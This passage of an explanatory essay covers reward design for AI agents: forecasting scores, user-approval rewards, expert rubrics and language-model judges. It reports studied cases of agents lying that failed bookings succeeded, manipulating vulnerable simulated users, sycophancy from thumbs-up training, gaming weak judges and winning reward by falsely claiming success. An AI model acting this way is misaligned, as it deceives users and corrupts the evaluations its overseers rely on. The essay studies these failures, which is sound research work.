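A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, that forecast scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% would average 0.30 and one of 50% would average 0.25. Luck affects each result, but over many questions the best strategy is to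 give the true probability.

Turtel and colleagues trained the model on a different score with the same property. The model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the model's forecasts were nearly useless before training and moderately informative afterward. The researchers work for a company that sells forecasting tools, but other groups have also found gains.

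In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that also searches for its own evidence. They used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for forecasts on several dates before each event was settled. On later events, the agent's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher because they add the squared errors for every possible outcome, and giving each outcome the same probability would score 0.771. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a similar agent on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its probabilities matched the real frequencies 30–40% better, and it attempted 2.25 searches per forecast, down from 3.8. These results are good evidence that outcomes can teach an agent to find and weigh information about public events.

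The training algorithm can still distort what the agent learns from a true answer. The original GRPO does this when the agent learns to forecast, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the agent's forecasts vary slightly around that figure. The gap between the scores of a 68% forecast and a 72% forecast is more than twice as large if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap the same size in both cases, so training penalizes overconfidence too little.

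Ye and colleagues derive a formula for large groups under which training would push these forecasts towards about 84%, so they leave the division out. In their experiments, including it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the agent's top choice was right. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

### From forecasts to decisions

Forecasting questions are also filtered. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on events that haven't happened yet. Each evening's questions should be answerable by the next evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The system removes questions that public evidence can't settle objectively. Turtel and colleagues also discard questions whose outcomes their system can't determine with high confidence. These rules are sensible, but they exclude questions that experts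 may still dispute decades later, such as whether a research programme rests on a sound idea.

Decisions also produce far fewer results than forecasts do. Suppose a good plan for a new branch succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 40%. If the owner tries each plan once, there is a 16% chance that only the poor plan succeeds and a 48% chance that the two results are the same. If she tries each plan 25 times, the good plan will have more successes about 90% of the time. An agent can answer 50 forecasting questions in an afternoon, but an owner who opens one branch every three years would need 150 years to open 50.

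Additional forecasts about the same event add less information than they seem to. The training set for *AlphaBet* contains 3,965 combinations of event and date but only 1,028 events. A surprise court ruling could make all the forecasts about one event look bad at once. Ye and colleagues allow for this in their evaluation by grouping forecasts by event when they calculate the uncertainty in the results.

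Judging a decision by what the person knew at the time can reduce the effect of luck. Rahman and colleagues use this standard for agents' mistakes, and their human annotators agreed fairly well on where each run first went wrong. But the tasks involved software and data analysis, where a wrong step is usually easier to identify than a poor choice of strategy. Language-model judges found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs.

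A bigger problem is that a decision changes what happens next, so its outcome doesn't show how the alternatives would have turned out. If a restaurant owner opens a branch and loses money, she still doesn't know whether she would have done better by renovating her first restaurant. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature is easier to check because it doesn't affect the weather, so one outcome can score every possible forecast. GRPO needs to compare several attempts at the same task, but several agents can't each make a different decision for the same restaurant on the same day.

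A simulation can restart from the same point for each attempt. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and the benchmark measures its financial returns. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that controlled stock by fixed rules. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximise its own net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind.

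A program can calculate profit exactly in a simulated business, but the simulation depends on its designers' assumptions. If the simulated customers barely react to a price rise, an agent will learn to raise prices, whether or not real customers would accept it. A fixed end date can also reward short-term thinking. If the simulation ends on day 90, an agent gains nothing from an investment that would pay off on day 100, unless the score includes the value of what remains at the end. Profit is also only as reliable as the accounts. Sugiura and colleagues separately test whether agents inflate their figures under pressure to meet performance targets.

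Real outcomes don't depend on the designers' assumptions, but they can go out of date. The *AlphaBet* agent trained on forecasts up to February 2026 and improved on events from March to May, so what it learned lasted at least a few months. If a developer waited three years to score the restaurant decision, the result would reflect old rents and competitors, and the model that made it would probably be obsolete. Chen and colleagues worry about a similar delay in alignment research. Some failures may appear only when agents work for days, so testing a remedy could require many long runs, while capabilities research continues to get faster feedback.

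## What if the outcome lies in people's lives?

A counselling session is meant to change how someone feels and lives, so a failed one may leave no record at all, whereas a failed restaurant branch at least leaves a loss in the accounts. Much teaching, medical advice and customer service has the same problem, and people already go to chatbots for a lot of it. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* cites Anthropic's figures on conversations in which users sought personal guidance: 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Some users told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that they couldn't afford professional help.

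Training an agent for this work requires a score long before anyone knows the outcome, so developers need a substitute measure, such as whether the user liked the reply, whether experts approve of it, or whether the user then did something a program can count.

### A refund that passes

Suppose a wheel comes off a customer's new pushchair, and she asks the shop's support agent for a refund. The agent refunds £180 and promises the money will arrive tomorrow, although the bank takes ten days. It records the reason for the return as "changed mind". That evening the customer buys another pushchair and goes overdrawn.

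The checker finds one refund of £180 on the right order in the database and gives the agent a 1. The database doesn't show that the agent misled the customer or that she paid an overdraft fee as a result. The wrong reason code may do more harm, because if the shop uses those codes to decide when to recall a product, another family will keep using the same model until its wheel comes off too.

A better checker could catch part of this by comparing the promised date with the bank's processing time, and the reason code with the complaint. A language model could write both tests in a minute, once someone had thought of them. But the tests wouldn't show how the false promise affected the customer, or what happened to the other family.

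### Asking the user

A customer's thumbs-up can reflect things that the database doesn't contain, but she will probably click the button right after the conversation, before she knows whether the promised refund will arrive.

OpenAI learned this from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

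OpenAI's automatic evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

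The explanation is tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It is clearer why the trial with users missed the problem. The trial also measured approval, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

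Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced more extreme versions of this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small models on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user asks the agent to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the agent learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

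A database checker would catch that lie because there is no booking. But Williams and colleagues also had a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. If the user decides not to go, an empty bookings table is the correct final state, so the checker would pass the agent.

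In another setting, the agent played a therapist, and only 2% of its users would reward it for encouraging things like drug use. It learned to encourage such behavior in those users and give everyone else sensible advice, and its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. The researchers wrote the exploitable users into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common such people are.

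Later studies have used real people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one willing to disagree. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its replies 9% higher. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These are intentions, and the participants may have behaved better or worse afterwards. But the problem also appears in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, among rated conversations with Claude, those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or choices received a larger share of thumbs-up than conversations in general.

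This work supports the basic point that people often reward advice that isn't good for them. But none of it tests whether a deployed model has learned to single out vulnerable users, which was the most alarming result of 2024.

Meta has deliberately trained a model on user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a heart, and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, putting a small weight on hearts increased their number by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly with the small weight. Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, and when hearts had too much weight, the model learned to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

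Han and colleagues defend hearts as a stand-in because people who give more of them are more likely to keep using the chatbot. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts goes with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If half of users would normally stay, that is a difference between 50% and about 52%. But staying is weak evidence of benefit, since Cheng's participants were also more eager to return to the sycophantic model.

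Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right if ratings help catch bad responses but don't confirm good ones.

### Asking an expert

Experts should be harder to flatter, and physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. The best models doubled their average score within a year, but performance dropped by a third in the worst cases, and models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. An average hides these failures, because a model that handles 99 sore throats well but sends home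 one patient with a heart attack still has an excellent average.

Even a perfect score on such a rubric measures only the reply. If a man with chest pain writes in, the reply can earn credit for telling him to call an ambulance, but whether he calls one may depend on whether the advice came in the first line or the ninth, and whether he believed it.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with both an expert-based score and a later outcome. The team hired clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to write rubrics and grade sample advice, then trained a small model on the grades. The model distinguished safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group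 talked about hobbies.

The grader checked every message, and people later reviewed the ones it had flagged. Only 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. The researchers estimated well-being from standard questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice had slightly worse well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group reported following the advice, but the group's well-being was no better than that of the hobby group.

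The advice was almost faultless by the experts' standard but did no measurable good compared with a chat about hobbies. Both results can be true because the rubric tested only for harm. Experts who judge benefit directly can be much more enthusiastic. In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted answers on Reddit, including for effectiveness, and preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure. Advice from the same GPT-4o family made no lasting difference in the trial, but the questions and the people were different, and one 20-minute conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, whoever gives the advice.

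Experts also have to decide which qualities matter most. In *MentalHospital* (2026), language models and clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The clinicians scored 1.22 for expressed empathy, against 2.16 for the best models, but beat the strongest medical model by 37 percentage points on objective measures of clinical competence. Whether a reward favoured the models or the clinicians would therefore depend on how it weighted empathy against competence. The way to settle the weights is to see which patients recover, which a simulation can't show.

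### Counting what people do

Some effects on people are easy to count. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a short text conversation. Some talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and others talked to Claude Opus 4.6. People gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser, and 21p more after talking to Claude, than a control group that had chatted about a neutral topic.

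A program could turn those pennies into a reward immediately and without error, but it could do the same if the charity were a fraud. The money probably does some good because the researchers chose Save the Children, and raising more would not have made a worse charity a better choice. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation.

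Counting donations or changed minds also doesn't show whether the persuader told the truth. In the same paper's experiments on political opinions, conversations with more factual claims shifted people further, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

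An earlier study came close to using persuasion as a reward. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. Open models then wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

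That is a small loss of accuracy, and dishonesty may not have caused it. A model told to invent facts became less accurate but no more persuasive. The reward model seems to have given higher scores to replies with more claims, and more of those claims happened to be wrong. If so, a reward that doesn't measure accuracy can reduce it even when false claims don't raise the score.

Teaching and negotiation also produce numbers that can miss the outcome. A tutoring agent can raise a pupil's test score by drilling the most likely questions, whether or not she can use the method a year later. An agent that negotiates leases can report the exact rent it obtained, but by that measure a lease counts as a success even if the tenant signed because she misunderstood the notice period.

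### People outside the conversation

The tenant at least takes part in the negotiation. Suppose instead that a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding. The chatbot tells him he was protecting his boundaries, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. His sister never gets to rate the reply or give the chatbot her account.

Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. They also gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit votes don't settle who was morally wrong, but the voters, like the models, had read only the poster's side.

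A rubric could require a reply to consider the sister's position, and a judge could easily check that. Designers can also protect some outsiders in a database, for example by checking that the agent did not change other customers' orders. Both measures depend on someone thinking of the affected person in advance, and few people who write a task about a refund will think of the pushchair's next owner.

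Some harm to third parties doesn't appear in any single case. A support agent might learn to offer generous refunds to customers who threaten a bad review. Each refund is within the rules and each recipient is pleased, but the shop recovers the cost through higher prices, which customers who made no threats pay too. A checker that scores one conversation at a time would pass every one of these conversations.

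### Why not learn from real outcomes?

Reinforcement learning needs failures to compare with successes. Trainers can restore a copy of a website after an agent ruins it, but they can't do the same for a patient who has stopped taking her medication on the agent's advice. Few ethics committees would let them test several kinds of advice on patients to find out which was worst.

Even studies without training have to avoid the cases that matter most. Luettgau and colleagues limited theirs to one conversation with members of the general public, partly for safety, and replaced messages that the grader flagged as harmful before anyone could read them. Without that filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The filter was clearly right, but because of it the trial can't show how those messages would have affected people. Williams and colleagues give ethics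 as one reason for using simulated users.

Privacy is another obstacle. To score advice about a marriage, someone has to keep the conversation and ask about the marriage months later. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't release most of the transcripts from the 2026 persuasion experiments because they often contain personal data, and because transcripts labelled with their effect on people could be used to train more persuasive models.

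Trainers can avoid new experiments by training an agent on records of past cases. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for fields such as healthcare, but warns that an agent may behave unpredictably once conditions differ from those in the records. Like the restaurant owner's accounts, the records also show only what followed the choice someone actually made.

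Randomised trials get around this by including people who didn't get the advice. In the trial of GPT-4o, participants who said they had followed its personal advice improved more than those who hadn't. But people in the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, improved at least as much if they followed a suggestion. This may be because people who are ready to change something tend to feel better. Without the control group, the first result would have looked like good evidence that the advice worked.

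A control group also helps when success means preventing a decline. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot, among US college students. The trial tested whether the app improved students' well-being or kept it from getting worse. If everyone's mood drops before exams, an app that halves the drop is valuable, but simply comparing mood before and after would make it look harmful.

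Trials are far too slow and expensive to score every attempt, as training requires. Suppose 50% of people are better off after advice from the current model and 52% after advice from a new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 10,000 people for each model. If the figure for the new model were 60%, about 400 for each would be enough. Either trial would produce only one comparison between two finished models.

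Using trials to test the stand-in is more realistic. Han and colleagues at Meta compared their reward model's predictions with the hearts that ten versions of the chatbot later received, and found a correlation of 0.95. The same test would be much more valuable if it measured well-being after three months instead of hearts. It would also be harder, because very long-term signals can be difficult to predict, as Han and colleagues warn.

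Following up later can change the measured effect a lot. In the 2026 experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect was 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation and 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later. A reward based on the first figure would have overstated the lasting effect almost sevenfold.

### When a stand-in is enough

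Most refund cases carry less risk than the one with the dangerous pushchair. The customer wants her money back, and the database shows whether the shop sent it. If the amount is wrong, she will write again. Within a few weeks, the shop can count reopened cases and disputed payments, and it can correct most mistakes by paying someone. A thumbs-down usually points to a real fault. A small reward for approval may even help here, as Meta's milder version got more hearts with little loss of helpfulness. Testing every update to a refund agent in a randomised trial would delay useful improvements and prevent very little harm. Companies have long managed human support staff using similar measures.

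This argument is convincing as long as customers can find out about mistakes and the company has no reason to prefer that they don't. It is weaker when a customer calls to cancel a subscription. An agent might offer her three months at half price and mention only briefly that the full price returns afterwards. She gives the call a thumbs-up because of the discount, it gets full marks on a politeness rubric, and the database records one more customer who stayed. The call does well on all three proxies, but she is still paying for something she meant to cancel. The company could find out how often this happens by phoning a few hundred customers who accepted the offer in the fourth month after their calls.

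## How much of the gap do language-model judges cover?

A language-model judge can score anything that appears in the text or screenshots it receives, including tone, relevance and whether the reasons support the conclusion. The company's database doesn't record how quickly the agent passed over the full price in the cancellation call, but a judge could detect this from a transcript. It couldn't determine from the transcript whether the customer was still paying four months later.

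Checkers and judges also tend to make different mistakes. A checker usually goes wrong because its author specified the wrong test, like the one that looked for darktable's tags in the wrong database. The same error then affects every attempt, and one repair fixes it. A judge is more likely to grade particular pieces of work wrongly, especially those that are nearly right, and changing a line of code can't fix those errors.

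Judges also cost much more to run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 12,519 medical prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the set. At that scale, a judge has to read about a million answers and grade them against rubrics that average about 26 criteria each. This expense is partly why developers often choose a weak, cheap judge.

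### Fooling the judge

Rubrics make judges more useful as a source of reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues compared training on rubric scores with training on a judge's single overall rating. Their best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Both methods use a judge, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with a checker.

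A rising rubric score also doesn't show whether the answers are getting better or the model is learning what the judge will wrongly accept. The latter is *reward hacking*, which means gaining a high reward without achieving the task's purpose.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by grading the same answers twice. One judge supplied the reward during training. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose scores were not used in training, then applied the same rubric with the same instructions. Only the judge differed, so any gap between the scores must come from the judge. The researchers counted a credit from the training judge as wrong only if all three stronger models rejected it.

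They repeated the training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept and measured what share of them, weighted by points, the whole panel rejected:

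| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

About 36% of the judges' wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might give full credit to an answer that tells a patient to stop taking ibuprofen, even though the criterion also requires explaining why. In another 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

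The 65% is a share of new credits, not of all credits, and it probably overstates how much the model learned to deceive. A borderline criterion can fail one check and pass the next by chance. Once real progress slows, these chance passes make up a larger share of new credits, even if the model hasn't learned any new ways to deceive.

Other measurements suggest the harm was real but limited. With the weak medical judge, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. By this measure, training with the weak judge produced about 60% of the strong judge's improvement, and would have produced more if it had stopped earlier.

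The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is only slightly less accurate than the others in an ordinary test. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on a separate set of answers, using a score that gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and the three panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. The gap of about four points grew much larger once a model had trained against the judge. The panel is also far from perfect, so some of the credits it rejected may have been right.

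A developer can't tell when to stop training by watching the training judge's score, and running the panel of three frontier models at every step is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no other judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

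### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

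On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became more complete (from 4.56 to 5.63) but less accurate (from 4.85 to 4.00) and much less concise (from 5.71 to 2.80). They also nearly tripled in length. The rubrics help explain these changes, because 90% of their points were for including something, such as a symptom or a disclaimer, and only 9% were for avoiding errors or other faults. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer should mention, but much harder to list all the ways it could mislead. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion and loses few points for padding.

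The 78.4% partly reflects how the researchers worded the comparison. When the panel graded without a rubric, they told it to look for conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which is close to a description of the trained model's main fault. No doctors compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

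The result still matters for generated rubrics, because a better judge can't deduct points for a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. But training with the strong judge instead of the weak one did cut the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The obvious next step is to add criteria for errors and padding, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

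### Choosing from thousands of attempts

Generating many honest attempts and keeping the one with the highest score can be enough to make a judge's mistakes matter, even if the model hasn't learned any tricks.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show this with programs of four instructions, such as "add 1" or "multiply by 3". Each task has a hidden program, and a candidate's true score is the share of eight test inputs on which its output matches the hidden program's. Their judge predicts this score without running the candidate, based on the program's length and which instructions and neighbouring pairs of instructions it contains. It was trained on 1,000 random programs with their true scores. They then selected the candidate the judge rated highest from increasingly large sets.

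*Soundness* here is the true score of the judge's choice divided by the score they would get by running every candidate and keeping the best:

| Candidates | Soundness of the judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.64 |
| 128 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 0.31 |
| 2,048 | 0.13 |

The fall from 1.00 overstates the problem, because any judge scores 1.00 when there is only one candidate. The true score of the judge's choice rose slightly overall, from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.104 with 2,048, although it peaked at around 512 and then fell. Running the programs would have raised it to 0.831, so the judge missed nearly all of the benefit of having more candidates.

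Random errors alone wouldn't do that harm. Suppose true quality and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The best of 16 candidates is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the candidate with the highest score from the judge is on average 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 above it. Under these assumptions, more candidates always help, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. The toy judge did worse because its errors followed a pattern. Some combinations of instructions got high predictions even in programs that didn't work, and a larger pool contained more of those programs.

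This setting is very small, and its judge is a simple regression, not a language model. In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, a similar judge plateaued instead of clearly declining, and a stronger one kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. Reddy and Karmakar also tested language-model judges that read Python code without running it. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the soundness of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.835 with two candidates to 0.729 with 32. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.855 to 0.821, a drop that could be due to chance. So the problem also appears with language-model judges, but much more mildly, and a better judge reduces it.

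A hand-written program can have the same weakness. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a model explains why an authorization policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can calculate exactly which features determined each decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and penalises it for citing others.

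Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the model on a plausible substitute, which scored only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to cite unnecessary ones. In one explanation, it cited eight features when only three mattered. That explanation gets full marks under the substitute. Under the true measure, F1, it has a recall of 1 because it cites all three relevant features, but a precision of only 3/8, or 0.375, so its score is 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55.

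By the end of training, the substitute's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score raised the true score to 0.871 on average. This experiment was also small, with one four-billion-parameter model and one kind of explanation. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated it with other software and models, training on the substitute did worse than training on the true score in all ten runs, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. They couldn't explain why the gap was smaller.

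### Watching an agent work

Judging an agent takes more reading than judging a short program. In one recording from *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a person designs a logo over 115 steps. The instructions were to draw a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it as requested. A judge that checks only for a finished logo will miss the mistake.

Lù and colleagues produced such cases by asking people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings gives a competent piece of work that does the wrong task. They tested eleven judges on 1,211 of the resulting items, some with the whole recording in a single prompt and some with tools for looking through it. The scores below are for the 528 hardest items, which Lù and colleagues selected because three other models often got them wrong:

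| Judge | Good runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Judges with similar averages can differ in ways that matter for training. If an agent succeeded on 30 of 100 tasks like these, GPT-5.5 with tools would accept about 22 good runs and 7 bad ones. Qwen without tools, whose average is only three points lower, would accept about 28 good runs and 27 bad ones, so nearly half of the runs it rewarded would be failures. On the easier items, both judges averaged above 92%, so either might be adequate for simpler tasks. Tools helped GPT-5.5 but made Qwen worse, so developers can't assume that giving a judge tools will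 improve it.

People made these recordings, so the judges never had to assess an agent that wrongly claimed to have finished. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by real agents across web, phone and desktop software. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. On 284 hard cases, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The human labellers had at first disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the tasks themselves.

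The judges rejected successful runs far less often than they accepted failed runs in which the agent declared success, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. If such a judge supplies the reward, the agent can earn it by convincingly claiming success. Sun and colleagues also found that the more reliable judges, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cost too much for the millions of verdicts that training needs. They trained two smaller judges that were nearly as reliable at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

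Long attempts are harder to judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, in which a judge chooses the better of two attempts at the same task. General language models, models trained to compare attempts, and models trained to score each attempt all did much worse on long attempts. Many of the weaker attempts contain redundant tool calls or repeated retries of a failing step, which a check of the final state would usually miss. Language models decided which attempt counted as better in most pairs, but two people who reviewed 291 pairs agreed well with each other, so the preferences are unlikely to be arbitrary.

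### A hint before the verdict

A judge may find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), a judge checks whether an agent has moved 200 rows into a new database. It queries the database, finds all 200 and gives the agent a score of 0.99. Brown and colleagues then add a false note saying a domain expert has reviewed the run and found some requirements unmet. The judge again finds all 200 rows but lowers the score to 0.70 and fails the run.

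Across four judges and five sets of tasks, notes like this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without one. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run changed about one in ten. On four of the five sets, false notes that an agent had failed did more damage than false notes that it had succeeded. The exception was a set of software repairs, where false notes of success did more damage.

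The two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often when they took more steps to investigate. In roughly 70% of their harmful reversals, they reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open models were less likely to defer to the note when they investigated for longer.

Few training pipelines would include a false note from an expert, but many pass along the result of an earlier check. A judge that is shown the checker's verdict may agree with it instead of giving a second opinion. OpenComputer avoided this by having its judge score every criterion independently of the checker. A note placed among the agent's own steps had about half the usual effect, so the judges seem to be influenced more by their instructions than by text in the record of the run.

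### Using both

A natural way to combine checkers and judges is to use a checker to filter attempts and a judge to grade those that pass. If the agent names the wrong apartment, its reward is zero, however clear its reply is. Otherwise, its reward is the judge's score for clarity.

This protects only the part that the checker measures. Once all eight attempts in a group name the right apartment, the checker scores them all the same, so any differences in reward come from the judge. As the agent masters the checkable part of a task, its training depends more on the judge, and the agent gains more from any habit that fools the judge.

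Separate scores can still work better than one overall verdict. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied a small engineering task in which a good candidate had to satisfy two conditions. They chose the best candidate from a batch using trained classifiers rather than language-model judges. Scoring the conditions separately, with one as a gate, captured 90–94% of the possible gain from choosing, compared with 49–60% for a single classifier of overall success.

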